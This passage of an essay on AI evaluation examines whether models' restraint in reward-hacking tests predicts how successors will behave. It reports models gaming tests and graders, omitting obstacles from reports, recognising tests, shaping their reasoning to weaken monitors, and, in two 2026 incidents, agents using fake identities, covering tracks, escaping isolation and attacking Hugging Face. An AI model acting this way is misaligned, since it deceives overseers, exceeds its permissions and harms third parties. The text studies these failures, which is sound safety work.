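The percentages Apollo reported would not by themselves overturn the result. If Astra recognised half of the 10,000 baseline runs as tests and behaved perfectly in all of those, the 17 falsifications would come from the other 5,000, which only doubles the rate to 0.34 percent. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. If Astra had silently recognised all but 100 of the runs, its rate in the remaining ones would be 17 percent. We can't tell from its written reasoning which of these is closer to the truth.

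Models can tell many tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), four open-source models sorted transcripts into tests and real use with scores of 0.78 to 0.81, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This doesn't show that a model considers the question unprompted. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that recognising a test, saying so and acting on it are different things.

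The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that mentioning a test had little effect on how open-weight reasoning models behaved on benchmarks. It also reports that Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being evaluated made covert actions less common. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that when Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' internal representation of being tested, the effect on safety-related behaviour differed between models in size and direction.

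According to the review, fine-tuning models on documents describing how evaluations work made them score as safer, even though the models never mentioned being tested. This is a particular problem for tests of successors, because researchers publish their honeypot designs and a later model may well be trained on them. It could then do better than its predecessor on the same honeypot without being any less inclined to cheat elsewhere.

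OpenAI has tried to measure how often a model's good behaviour depends on its reasoning about oversight. It defines "oversight gaming" as reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, and acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the result is supposed to mean. An automated monitor reads the model's reasoning in runs already graded as aligned and flags such cases. In the honeypot test, Astra seemed to reason mostly about whether the task was intentionally impossible, while GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned about how the honeypot was constructed. Neither model did consistently better on this measure across all the tests. OpenAI adds that the monitor's judgment relies on interpreting the model's reasoning and does not establish what caused the behaviour.

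This kind of monitoring also works less well if a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Among reasoning passages of similar length, Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. A low measured rate of oversight gaming in Astra is therefore weaker evidence that it rarely games oversight than the same rate would have been for its predecessor.

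There is some evidence that Astra's improvement reflects more than better test recognition. OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue more than 54,000 real coding tasks from inside the company, with simulated tools. Astra mentioned being evaluated in 9.6 percent of them and Sol in 2.8 percent. Astra received 53 percent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol overall, and about 57 percent fewer after OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned an evaluation. If Astra had behaved better mainly in the runs where it mentioned a test, excluding those tasks should have narrowed the gap. Test recognition that Astra didn't mention could still account for some of the gap.

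### Bringing out hidden behaviour by training

Testers can also try to bring out hidden behaviour by training the model further. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested this on models whose hidden abilities were known in advance. These models showed certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often recovered the hidden abilities without the password, and could also unlock other abilities that had different passwords. The method may be unreliable when good demonstrations are unavailable, for instance when a model's hidden abilities exceed the demonstrators'.

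This was encouraging for tests of dangerous capabilities, but it does not transfer well to tests of propensity. If a tester trains a model on demonstrations of cheating and the model then cheats, the tester learns that it can cheat, but not whether it was inclined to before the training.

Later work offers a way to make a model act as if it were not being tested, without teaching it the exploit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. When they then adjusted its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, it behaved during the test as it did with real users. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack. It is also unclear how well the method would work on a model that had learned to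 recognise tests by itself. None of these methods is guaranteed to work against a model that deliberately underperforms when it suspects a test.

Adjusting a model's activations, like applying extreme pressure, can change more than the tester intends. If a model normally declines an exploit but takes it after the adjustment, the adjustment may have removed the model's suspicion that it was being tested, or may have damaged its judgment more generally. Making the same adjustment on ordinary tasks, where the model has nothing to gain by cheating, would help show whether its judgment was damaged.

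## How many of the possible exploits did the test cover?

Suppose the tester has fixed every fault in the set-up, and the invented coding agent found the weak grading script, had plenty of time and no reason to suspect a test, and still reported the true timing. The tester knows how the agent treats one exploit, but the same task offers others. The agent could rewrite the script, tamper with the clock, save the answers from an earlier run and print them, or make the program fast only on the input the grader uses. A test's coverage is the share of possible exploits and situations it samples, and this test sampled one exploit in one situation. A successor that works on millions of tasks will meet many other exploits and situations, including some nobody has listed.

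### Which exploits end up in a test

Nobody has a full list of possible exploits, so testers can't sample them at random. They usually start with cases that someone has already caught. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives eight recurring flaw patterns from past incidents and turns them into a checklist for benchmark designers. A smaller suite, *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, has four scenarios that adapt and extend earlier published results. A suite built this way contains only exploits that an earlier model found and someone noticed.

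Testers also prefer exploits that are easy to score. In *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), agents can cheat on programming problems by hardcoding the expected answers or editing the test files, and software can detect the edits automatically. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) built a benchmark around just two exploits, tampering with the evaluator and reading held-out data during training, and both show up in file logs. An agent that measures its work in several reasonable ways and reports the most flattering result leaves much less evidence.

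Developers can often detect the exploits that a test covers. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers describe efforts to detect and prevent reward hacking during training on coding tasks, and to reduce it in released models. A test of a new model therefore tends to sample exploits that the model's training has already suppressed, so the measured rate is probably lower than the rate for exploits outside the test. For the older models that caused the incidents, the measured rate may be higher than the rate for other exploits, because the test suite includes exploits those models took.

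Known exploits are presumably also common ones, so a suite of them may help a lot in estimating how often an agent will cheat on routine coding work next month. The bias toward known exploits makes a forecast about a successor less reliable, because the successor may find exploits that no earlier model has found.

### A zero in the Reward Hacking Benchmark

Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* relies less on planted exploits. Thaman added no deliberate weaknesses, but left grading scripts and metadata where the agent could read them, as public benchmarks often do. The tasks come in four families: building a data pipeline, searching logs for the cause of a fault, speeding up a program, and reconstructing records from several files. Each family has six steps. The grader checks the last two against data or criteria that the agent can't see. Software then searches the record of each run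 for six categories of exploit:

- leakage, where the agent takes answers from files that lie next to the task;
- tampering with the code or settings that measure the result;
- sequence manipulation, such as faking the output of a step to skip the work;
- proxy gaming, where the output satisfies a shallow check but lacks the content;
- special-casing, where the solution works only on the visible tests;
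- denial of evaluation, such as crashing the grader.

In one log task, the honest solution takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 model finished in two calls by listing the folder, finding an index that already held the answers, and copying them.

Thaman ran 13 models on standard tasks and on harder versions of them. The harder versions had more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, but the same available exploits. The table lists the exploit rates of seven models and the most common exploit categories on standard tasks.

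| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks | Main exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | none |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% | none |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | leakage |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | sequence manipulation, proxy gaming |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% | leakage, special-casing |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | tampering, sequence manipulation |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | sequence manipulation, tampering |

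The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and initial training. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever scores well. The gap between 0.6 and 13.9 percent therefore probably reflects the later training, though the two training pipelines differ in more than one way.

On the harder tasks, both Claude models used exploits that they had left alone on the standard tasks. Neither increase is statistically significant by itself, but none of the 13 models cheated less when the honest work got harder. A test can therefore include an exploit that a model would use and still miss the situation in which the model uses it.

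The two measured rates of zero have an upper bound of 1.3 percent, assuming that each separately scored step is an independent observation. They also depend on how well the software detects exploits. A manual check of 50 runs that the software had not flagged found no missed exploits, but by the rule of three, up to about 6 percent of such runs could still contain them. Thaman calls the published rates lower bounds and warns that the detection rules may not catch new exploits by future models.

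Other suites give very different rates for the same models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs across one of its task suites, compared with 11.8 percent in Thaman's. Wang and colleagues cite METR as finding that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated in over 30 percent of evaluation runs. The highest of these figures for o3 is more than forty times the lowest. Each is the exploit rate for a particular collection of tasks, not for o3 in general.

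This makes it hard to interpret the zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The next model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, took the planted shortcut in about 70 percent of *BAITBENCH*'s machine-learning runs. Anthropic may have trained a more exploit-prone model, but the spread in o3's results shows that changing the test alone can produce a difference this large.

Test suites differ in whether the agent can succeed honestly. Both Claude 4.5 models completed more than 86 percent of Thaman's standard tasks, so they rarely needed an exploit. Thaman contrasts this design with *ImpossibleBench*, whose test cases have no honest solution, so any passing answer is an exploit. A model that never cheats in the first kind of test could still cheat often in the second.

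Thaman's agents also had no network access, so the test did not cover cheating through the web. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes UK AI Security Institute tests on cybersecurity tasks, in which all five frontier models cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Good behaviour in a data pipeline may not extend to tasks that require breaking into systems.

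### What 25 scenarios can represent

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models on 17 benchmarks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the tracker's test of reward hacking, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. The test counts three behaviours as reward hacking: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A file watcher on a grading script would not have detected this, so the tracker covers some exploits that Thaman's benchmark does not.

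GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest exploit rate, at 0.8 percent. The rate was 4.1 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Twenty-five scenarios are enough to distinguish the top of this ranking from the bottom. If the scenarios count equally, each can add at most 4 percentage points to a model's cheating rate, so Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of them, and one unusual scenario can't explain its result.

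The low scores are harder to interpret. If the test consists of 125 runs per model, a score of 0.8 percent means a single exploit. Even if the runs were fully independent, one exploit in 125 would be compatible with a true rate of about 4 percent, which is roughly what Opus 5.5 scored. The published interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The tracker therefore gives weak grounds for ranking either model above the other.

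A score of about 4 percent can also come from different kinds of models. One might cheat every time in one scenario and never in the other 24. Another might cheat in one of every five runs in five of the scenarios. The first has a specific weakness that a developer could perhaps find and fix, while the second has a mild general tendency to cheat, which will probably appear in many tasks outside the test. Gray Swan publishes its data by environment, which helps readers tell these cases apart.

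The sample provides no evidence about kinds of exploits that none of the scenarios contains. The 11 percent bound for 25 clean scenarios doesn't help, because it assumes the scenarios were drawn at random, and Gray Swan chose them. Other tests of the same models show how much the choice matters. According to iAfrica, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes, with a 2.3 percent failure rate within 15 attacks. The Gemini 4 models did worse on reward hacking, with scores between 8.0 and 19.5 percent. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. Leaving out an obstacle can make unfinished work look finished, so GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the best score on the tracker, may have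 got worse at something closely related.

### Do exploits share one disposition?

How much these gaps matter depends on whether a model has one general reluctance to use exploits or learns to avoid each kind separately, from separate experience. If the reluctance is general, a model that declines one exploit will decline most others.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 20 families of exploits, that a model has a 90 percent chance of being averse to any given family, and that testing a family always reveals whether the model is prone to it. If one disposition governs all 20, a clean result on a single family shows that the model is averse to the other 19 as well. If the model learned each aversion independently, the chance that it is averse to all 20 is 12 percent before any testing, and clean results on five families raise it only to 21 percent.

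Some of the best evidence for a shared disposition comes from training experiments. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave small open models an arithmetic game about combining a set of numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file containing the problem and the file containing the test that checks its answer, so it can solve the problem, change the problem, or change the test. The researchers can tell exactly which passes are fake by checking the arithmetic separately.

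The training had two stages. First, the researchers fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept every solution that passed the test, including the cheats, which made up about 1.2 percent (fewer than 200). Then they used reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test. The models hardly ever cheated after the first stage, but during the second, several learned to exploit the test within about 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating in over 96 percent of its answers. When the researchers skipped the first stage, only two of eight models learned to cheat. Llama3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero even after training on the solutions that included cheats.

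A tester who examined the fine-tuned models between the two stages would have recorded cheating rates near zero and missed that a few bad examples had made most of the larger models ready to cheat as soon as training rewarded it. For anyone forecasting a successor, this is more worrying than the final 96 percent, because a successor usually comes from further training.

Khalifa and colleagues report that the cheating then spread to other programming tasks, including HumanEval, a widely used set of coding problems. There a monitoring model counted an answer as cheating if it copied expected values from the visible tests or returned hardcoded results. This differs from overwriting a test file, so the models seem to have learned more than one way to cheat. But honest performance on the arithmetic game fell as cheating took over, so the models might instead have hardcoded answers because they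 had become worse at solving problems.

*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* found that reward hacking spread similarly across levels of harm. After training on exploits that did minor harm, a model's rate of successful exploits on tasks involving serious harm rose from 28 to 78 percent. The tasks were structurally similar, as the researchers acknowledge, so the model may have carried over a familiar pattern rather than a general willingness to cheat. Thaman also reviews work by Taylor and colleagues, who saw new kinds of reward hacking in models they had trained on low-stakes exploits, and work at Anthropic in which reward hacking learned in training led to sabotage-like behaviour in some evaluations.

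Thaman's own results suggest the same thing without any special training. Apart from ties, the 13 models rank in the same order of exploit rate in all four task families, as they would if each model had a general readiness to cheat. The data may not support such a consistent order. With ten instances of six steps per family, a single exploit would be 1.7 percent of the steps, yet some published family rates are as low as 0.3 percent, so they must involve additional runs or weighting. The large gap between models that cheat often and models that almost never do is more reliable than the exact order.

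*Countdown-Code* also provides evidence for separate learning. When the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated, it almost always rewrote the test and left the problem alone. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning only, cheated in about 60 percent of its answers. It always did so by changing the problem's target number to one it could reach, and never touched the test file. A tester who monitored only the test file would have missed all of this model's cheating.

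GPT-5.4 also used one exploit more than another in Roth and colleagues' word game, but a model can do this without being averse to the exploit it uses less. GPT-5.4 may never have found the hidden solution file, and a model whose preferred exploit always works doesn't need a second one. The 3B model's record doesn't show whether it would have rewritten the test if the target number had been locked. To find out, a tester would have to block the preferred exploit and run the test again.

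These results suggest that training raises or lowers a model's general readiness to exploit, while the examples and rewards it has encountered influence which exploits it uses. If so, when a model uses none of the exploits in a narrow test, we should lower our estimate of its exploit rate elsewhere, but by much less than we lower our estimate for the exploits tested.

The training experiments taught models to cheat and found that cheating spread. A model declining the tested exploits is reassuring only if restraint spreads too, and it may not spread as easily. A model can learn "pass the test by any means" from a few examples, but it could satisfy training against exploits by learning a list of forbidden moves.

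### When developers train against the exploits in the test

Suppose the invented coding agent cheats in 40 percent of runs in each of ten exploit families. Its developer trains it against six of them, and the rate in those six falls to 2 percent. The training may have made the agent averse to exploits in general, in which case the rate in the other four families will also be about 2 percent. Or the agent may have learned to avoid only the six, in which case it will still cheat in 40 percent of runs in the other four. A test of only the six families gives the same result in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is 1 however many runs it includes.

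The four untouched families are held-out exploit families, meaning kinds of exploit that the developer keeps out of training and uses only for testing. Even one run in each would help distinguish a generally averse agent from one that had learned to avoid only the other six. The first would have a 92 percent chance of getting through all four runs without an exploit and the second a 13 percent chance, a ratio of about 7. If the exploit rate in the held-out families instead fell from 40 to 21 percent, half of the improvement would have carried over. A developer could publish that fraction, which would be better evidence about exploits outside the test than the 2 percent rate is.

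For this to work, the held-out family must differ in kind from the families used in training. New tasks with the same readable answer file don't qualify, because an agent that has learned to leave answer files alone will pass them all. Thaman's six categories allow a more demanding split. For example, a developer could train against leakage and tampering and test on sequence manipulation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, described a problem he called the nearest unblocked strategy, which is a reason to expect trouble in the held-out families. If a system's goals favour some unwanted action and its developers penalise exactly that action, the system will tend to choose the most similar action that the penalty does not cover. An agent penalised for writing a false timing might instead slow down the clock and accurately report the false reading. Each new penalty rules out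 one action without changing the goals that made it attractive.

The argument depends on that last step. Yudkowsky had in mind a system that searches for the best way to satisfy a fixed criterion. But training a language model against an exploit may also change what it tends to pursue, and then nothing may push it towards the neighbouring exploit. In Roth and colleagues' game, Gemini 3.1 Pro moved from a rejected bug to searching for the stored word, which fits Yudkowsky's pattern on a small scale.

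More encouragingly, the average exploit rate in Thaman's benchmark fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent when Thaman blocked exploits by protecting the grading files, hiding metadata and checking each step, while task success hardly changed (83.2 against 82.8 percent). In the log task, the agent that had copied the answers from an index did the work honestly once the index was gone. If these agents had been determined to cheat, more of them should have switched to another exploit. But they could still do the tasks honestly, and the software checked only for the same six categories of exploit, so it could have missed a switch to a new kind. Thaman expects diminishing returns from such defences as models get better at finding subtler exploits.

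A test built after training has ended offers another check, because the developer can't have trained on it. The Frontier Hazard Tracker comes close to this for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, more than two months before the tracker's launch. Opus 5.5's result was 4.1 percent, compared with 14.1 percent for the older Claude Opus 5. Training on the published scenarios can't explain the difference, but training on similar exploits could. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so a developer may have seen comparable material before the launch.

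Both methods become less informative with use. Once a developer has seen the results on a held-out family and adjusted the training in response, that family no longer tests how the model behaves beyond its training. The tracker's scenarios will be less informative about models trained after its launch, which include the successors being forecast. Testers therefore need a steady supply of new exploit families. Wang and colleagues have built BenchJack, a system in which coding agents audit benchmarks for possible exploits. It could find flaws that human designers overlooked, but it would miss any that today's agents can't detect.

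## Which strategies lie beyond the tested model's ability?

Even a test that included every family of exploit would show only what the tested model does with exploits it is able to use. Suppose the invented coding agent's grading script ran on another machine, and cheating meant breaking into that machine, changing one function and restoring the original before anyone looked. Even an agent disposed to cheat might leave this exploit alone because it couldn't carry it out. Such an exploit is a capability-gated strategy, which a model can use, or benefit from, only above some level of ability. A model below that level can't decline the strategy in the sense used here, because declining requires an exploit the model could use.

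An exploit has to pass four gates before it does an agent any good:

- **Finding:** the agent notices that the opportunity exists.
- **Execution:** it carries the exploit out without breaking something on the way.
- **Concealment:** nobody notices in time to cancel the result.
- **Payoff:** the agent can make use of what it gets.

Planting an answer file spares the agent from having to find an exploit, and also makes the exploit easy to carry out if the agent only has to read the file. Two other obstacles may remain. An agent that copies the answers may expect a reviewer to ask how it got them, and one that finds an administrator's password gains little if it doesn't know what to do with the access.

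Suppose a tester gives an agent an exploit. The agent has an 80 percent chance of executing it and, if it does, a 25 percent chance of escaping notice, so its overall chance of success is 20 percent. A successor that is no better at executing the exploit but escapes notice 75 percent of the time would succeed 60 percent of the time. The tester removed the need to find the exploit, but the successor is better at hiding it.

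### The same values can lead to different choices

Suppose the agent gains 10 if an exploit succeeds, loses 5 if it fails, and gets 1 from honest work. If its chance of success is p, the exploit is worth 10p − 5(1 − p), or 15p − 5, on average. This is more than honest work is worth only when p is above 40 percent. At 20 percent the exploit is worth −2 and the agent declines. At 60 percent it is worth 4 and the agent takes it, although its values are the same.

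A tester who watched the 20 percent agent decline a thousand times would learn nothing about whether it has these values or rejects exploits on principle, because both kinds of agent would decline every time.

If honest work is worth 6, the threshold rises to 11/15, or about 73 percent, and the agent with a 60 percent chance declines as well. Honest work might be worth more because the agent has become better at its job, which would be a good reason to expect fewer exploits from a successor. But the 6 might also include what the agent expects to gain later by keeping its users' trust. In that case the agent is waiting for a better opportunity, though its declines look the same as those of an agent that has become better at its job.

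Now set the chance of success to 95 percent, as when a tester hands over an exploit that plainly works and nobody seems to be checking. The exploit is worth 9.25. An agent with the original values would take it, even if honest work paid 6, so a decline rules out both versions. This is a real strength of amplified tests. A decline is still compatible with several kinds of agent that would exploit under other conditions:

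- One agent doesn't believe the 95 percent. It suspects a honeypot and puts its real chance at 20 percent.
- Another fears failure much more. If failure costs it 200, its threshold is 95.7 percent, so it declines at 95 percent and exploits at 99.
- A third dislikes exploits, but only up to a price. If it counts the exploit itself as a cost of 9, the one on offer is worth just 0.25 and it declines. If the prize were 100 instead of 10, the exploit would be worth about 86.

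The last case matters for successors because users will probably trust them with more, so the prizes will be larger.

Training can produce a similar threshold even if language models don't weigh up payoffs like this. If an exploit usually fails during training, the model gets little reward for trying it and tends to stop. Once a model is skilled enough that the exploit usually works, the same training reinforces it.

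### Abrupt shifts in simple agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt provided the first systematic evidence that more capable agents can shift abruptly to exploiting a flawed reward. They trained neural networks, much simpler than language models, to control traffic, set COVID restrictions, give insulin to a diabetic patient and play the Atari game Riverraid. Across these tasks, they wrote nine rewards that each differed somewhat from the true goal. They varied the networks' parameter counts by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. They also varied training time in the Atari game, the precision of the agent's actions in the traffic task, and the quality of its information about infections in the COVID task.

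In one traffic task, a network controls a car joining a highway. The true goal includes short commutes, but the flawed reward measures average speed. Smaller networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp and left it there. This raised the average speed, because the highway held far more cars than the ramp, but it made the average commute much longer. Any network could have braked, but the smaller ones apparently never learned that stopping would increase the reward.

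| Environment | Flawed rewards | True reward fell in larger networks | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Atari Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Greater ability did no harm under four of the nine rewards. In one version of Riverraid, where the flawed reward favoured surviving without shooting, larger networks flew better and also scored higher on the true measure.

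Some of the harmful cases aren't what most people would call cheating. The larger COVID network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept infections down but did political damage that its reward didn't count. Pan and colleagues also trained every network on the flawed reward, with nothing to discourage exploits. The smaller networks therefore weren't declining exploits, so the study can't show that restraint disappears as models improve.

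The results show that good behaviour in smaller systems can end without much warning. Measurements of the smaller traffic networks alone would have given no reason to expect a larger one to park on the ramp. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends is not enough to ensure safety. They also tried to detect bad networks automatically by comparing each network's actions with those of a trusted, usually smaller one. Every detector they reported scored below 60 percent on at least one task, on a measure where guessing gives 50.

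### Language models can describe an exploit before they use it much

Language models can at least answer questions about an exploit, and their answers may give some warning. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained open models on programming problems, rewarding them for passing a set of tests with three known weaknesses. They used a stricter set, kept out of training, to check which solutions were actually correct. At intervals, they showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the flawed tests would accept it, and what would let a wrong answer through.

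In the main experiment, a model with 14 billion parameters began to recognise incorrect solutions at about step 27 of training, to predict what the tests would accept at about step 47, and to explain the exploits at about step 103. It started cheating in a sustained way, in at least a quarter of its answers, only at about step 164. For the roughly sixty steps in between, it could often explain how to cheat but cheated in less than a quarter of its answers.

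The answers to the three questions also helped to predict later cheating. Versions of the model that did well on all three but cheated on less than 5 percent of tasks were cheating on 37 percent twenty steps later. Versions that did poorly on the questions but already cheated on 15 to 30 percent of tasks reached only 25 percent. As in *Countdown-Code*, a test of the first group could have shown little or no cheating just before it became common.

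However, knowing about an exploit doesn't make a model prone to use it. When Beigi and colleagues switched an already cheating model to the honest reward, its cheating fell from 40 percent to 3 percent, but its answers to the three questions hardly changed, so the switch had suppressed the behaviour without removing the knowledge. When the flawed reward returned, the model took 22 steps to reach cheating in a quarter of its answers again, compared with 164 the first time. Any capable programmer could also answer the three questions. The model's answers to them predicted cheating here because the training went on to reward it, so whether such answers would predict a successor's behaviour depends on what the successor's training rewards.

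The evidence on scale is weaker. Beigi and colleagues observed that larger models trained on flawed rewards began to reason explicitly about the reward and how to satisfy it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which revisits a set of simple grid-based safety tests, attributes reward hacking to capable models optimising flawed objectives, not to particular training choices. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, does not infer a general effect of scale from exploit rates across models, because those models also differ in training, prompts, architecture and tasks. This caution seems right, since only the developers of the leading language models can change a model's size while keeping the reward fixed, as Pan and colleagues did with their networks.

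### An attack on real software during a government test

Two incidents in July 2026 involved strategies that no tester had planted. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge in which agents had to break into simulated networks and retrieve a piece of data. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of 122 runs.

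Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The remaining 44 runs used five other models, and AISI found no such actions in them. Some agents found and reused accounts and files that earlier agents had left online, so the runs weren't independent and these figures aren't clean exploit rates.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

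The agent had found a strategy and carried out much of it, but failed to conceal what it was doing. AISI warns that in several cases only human vigilance prevented success, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. An agent with the same aims but a more realistic view of its chances might have expected the maintainer to object and never tried, in which case its run would have looked clean.

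AISI's decisions before the incident resemble the inference that a well-behaved model's successor will also behave well. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models, and it acknowledges that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced. It also didn't tell the agents to avoid social engineering, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

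The incident is poor evidence about how often models would do this elsewhere. Some prompts were misconfigured and led the agent to believe the task had no solution within its scope, although it also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood it was acting on the real world. OpenAI (2026) adds, in its account of GPT-5.6 Sol's part, that the prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. AISI later tested models on simulated opportunities for this kind of attack, where it could control such details.

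### Agents that held back from a working exploit

The other incident began in an OpenAI test called ExploitGym, which measures whether agents can turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks. An agent proves success by submitting a "flag", a piece of data it should be able to obtain only by completing the attack. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but the agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared service for installing software and later reached the internet through it.

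METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report confirms that they compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems.

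The events before the attack matter more for interpreting a decline. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks without doing the task. METR understands that they could have submitted these flags and passed. But the agents believed, from reading the ExploitGym paper, that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and disqualify them, though OpenAI had not implemented such a check.

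Agents that knew about this shortcut but did not use it meet the definition of a decline. Their messages and reasoning showed that they wanted to cheat but thought they would be caught. They then spent days looking for ways to make a flag seem legitimate, by replacing the software they were supposed to attack, altering the records of their own work or interfering with the grading. A tester who saw only that the flags went unused might have credited the agents with restraint.

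The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. METR believes the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the tasks. The motive remains somewhat uncertain because METR's team had six days on site and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable.

The agents also used a strategy that would make no sense for one agent alone. Some believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they ran experiments that risked their scores to gather information for the others. Working in a group can therefore make a strategy worthwhile without any increase in individual ability. This strategy isn't available in a honeypot test that runs one agent at a time, however capable the agent is.

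A passage quoted in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* describes an agent that recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Roughly 500 board users didn't join the attack, but they shouldn't all count as refusals, since some may have stopped running before it began.

### Was it ability or training?

Greater ability alone doesn't explain the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the internal research model mainly responsible as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Training had also sometimes rewarded that model for exploits. In one task, which required recreating a software library without seeing the original, an agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing of this kind increased over training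 runs that contributed to the model. Because the model's propensities had changed along with its skills, the incident doesn't show how a model with fixed values would behave once new exploits came within its ability.

The earlier history suggests that a model can reveal its willingness to exploit before it has the ability to succeed. On 8 May an agent in training, stuck on a task that needed files from the internet, attacked the software-installation service to get online and failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, partly with information from the message board. In the threshold example, an agent that believes it has a 60 percent chance of success but actually has a 20 percent chance will try the exploit and usually fail, revealing its willingness.

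Testers should therefore record failed attempts, and someone has to act on them. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its internal network. The staff on call traced the scans to ExploitGym and advised that the run didn't need to stop.

### Good behaviour that depends on weakness

Philosophers and AI researchers anticipated parts of this problem before language model agents existed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI with harmful goals would have reason to cooperate while it was weak, because people would otherwise correct it or shut it down. It would act on those goals only once it was strong enough to succeed. He called this the treacherous turn. If he is right, harmless and harmful systems behave alike during testing.

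Yudkowsky's idea of a context disaster involves no such patience or pretence. Arbital's *Context disaster*, an entry in an online collection of writing on AI alignment, describes a system whose preferences lead to good results while it has only a few options. When it becomes smarter or gains more resources, the same preferences lead it to choose something worse from a wider range. The agent with a 40 percent threshold is a small example, because it never hides anything and its behaviour changes only when its chance of success does.

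According to Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, testers can safely observe how a model behaves when it has no dangerous option that would work. They need to know how it behaves when it has one, but they can't find out by offering it a real chance to do serious damage. They have to generalise from the safe cases, and a first mistake may be very harmful.

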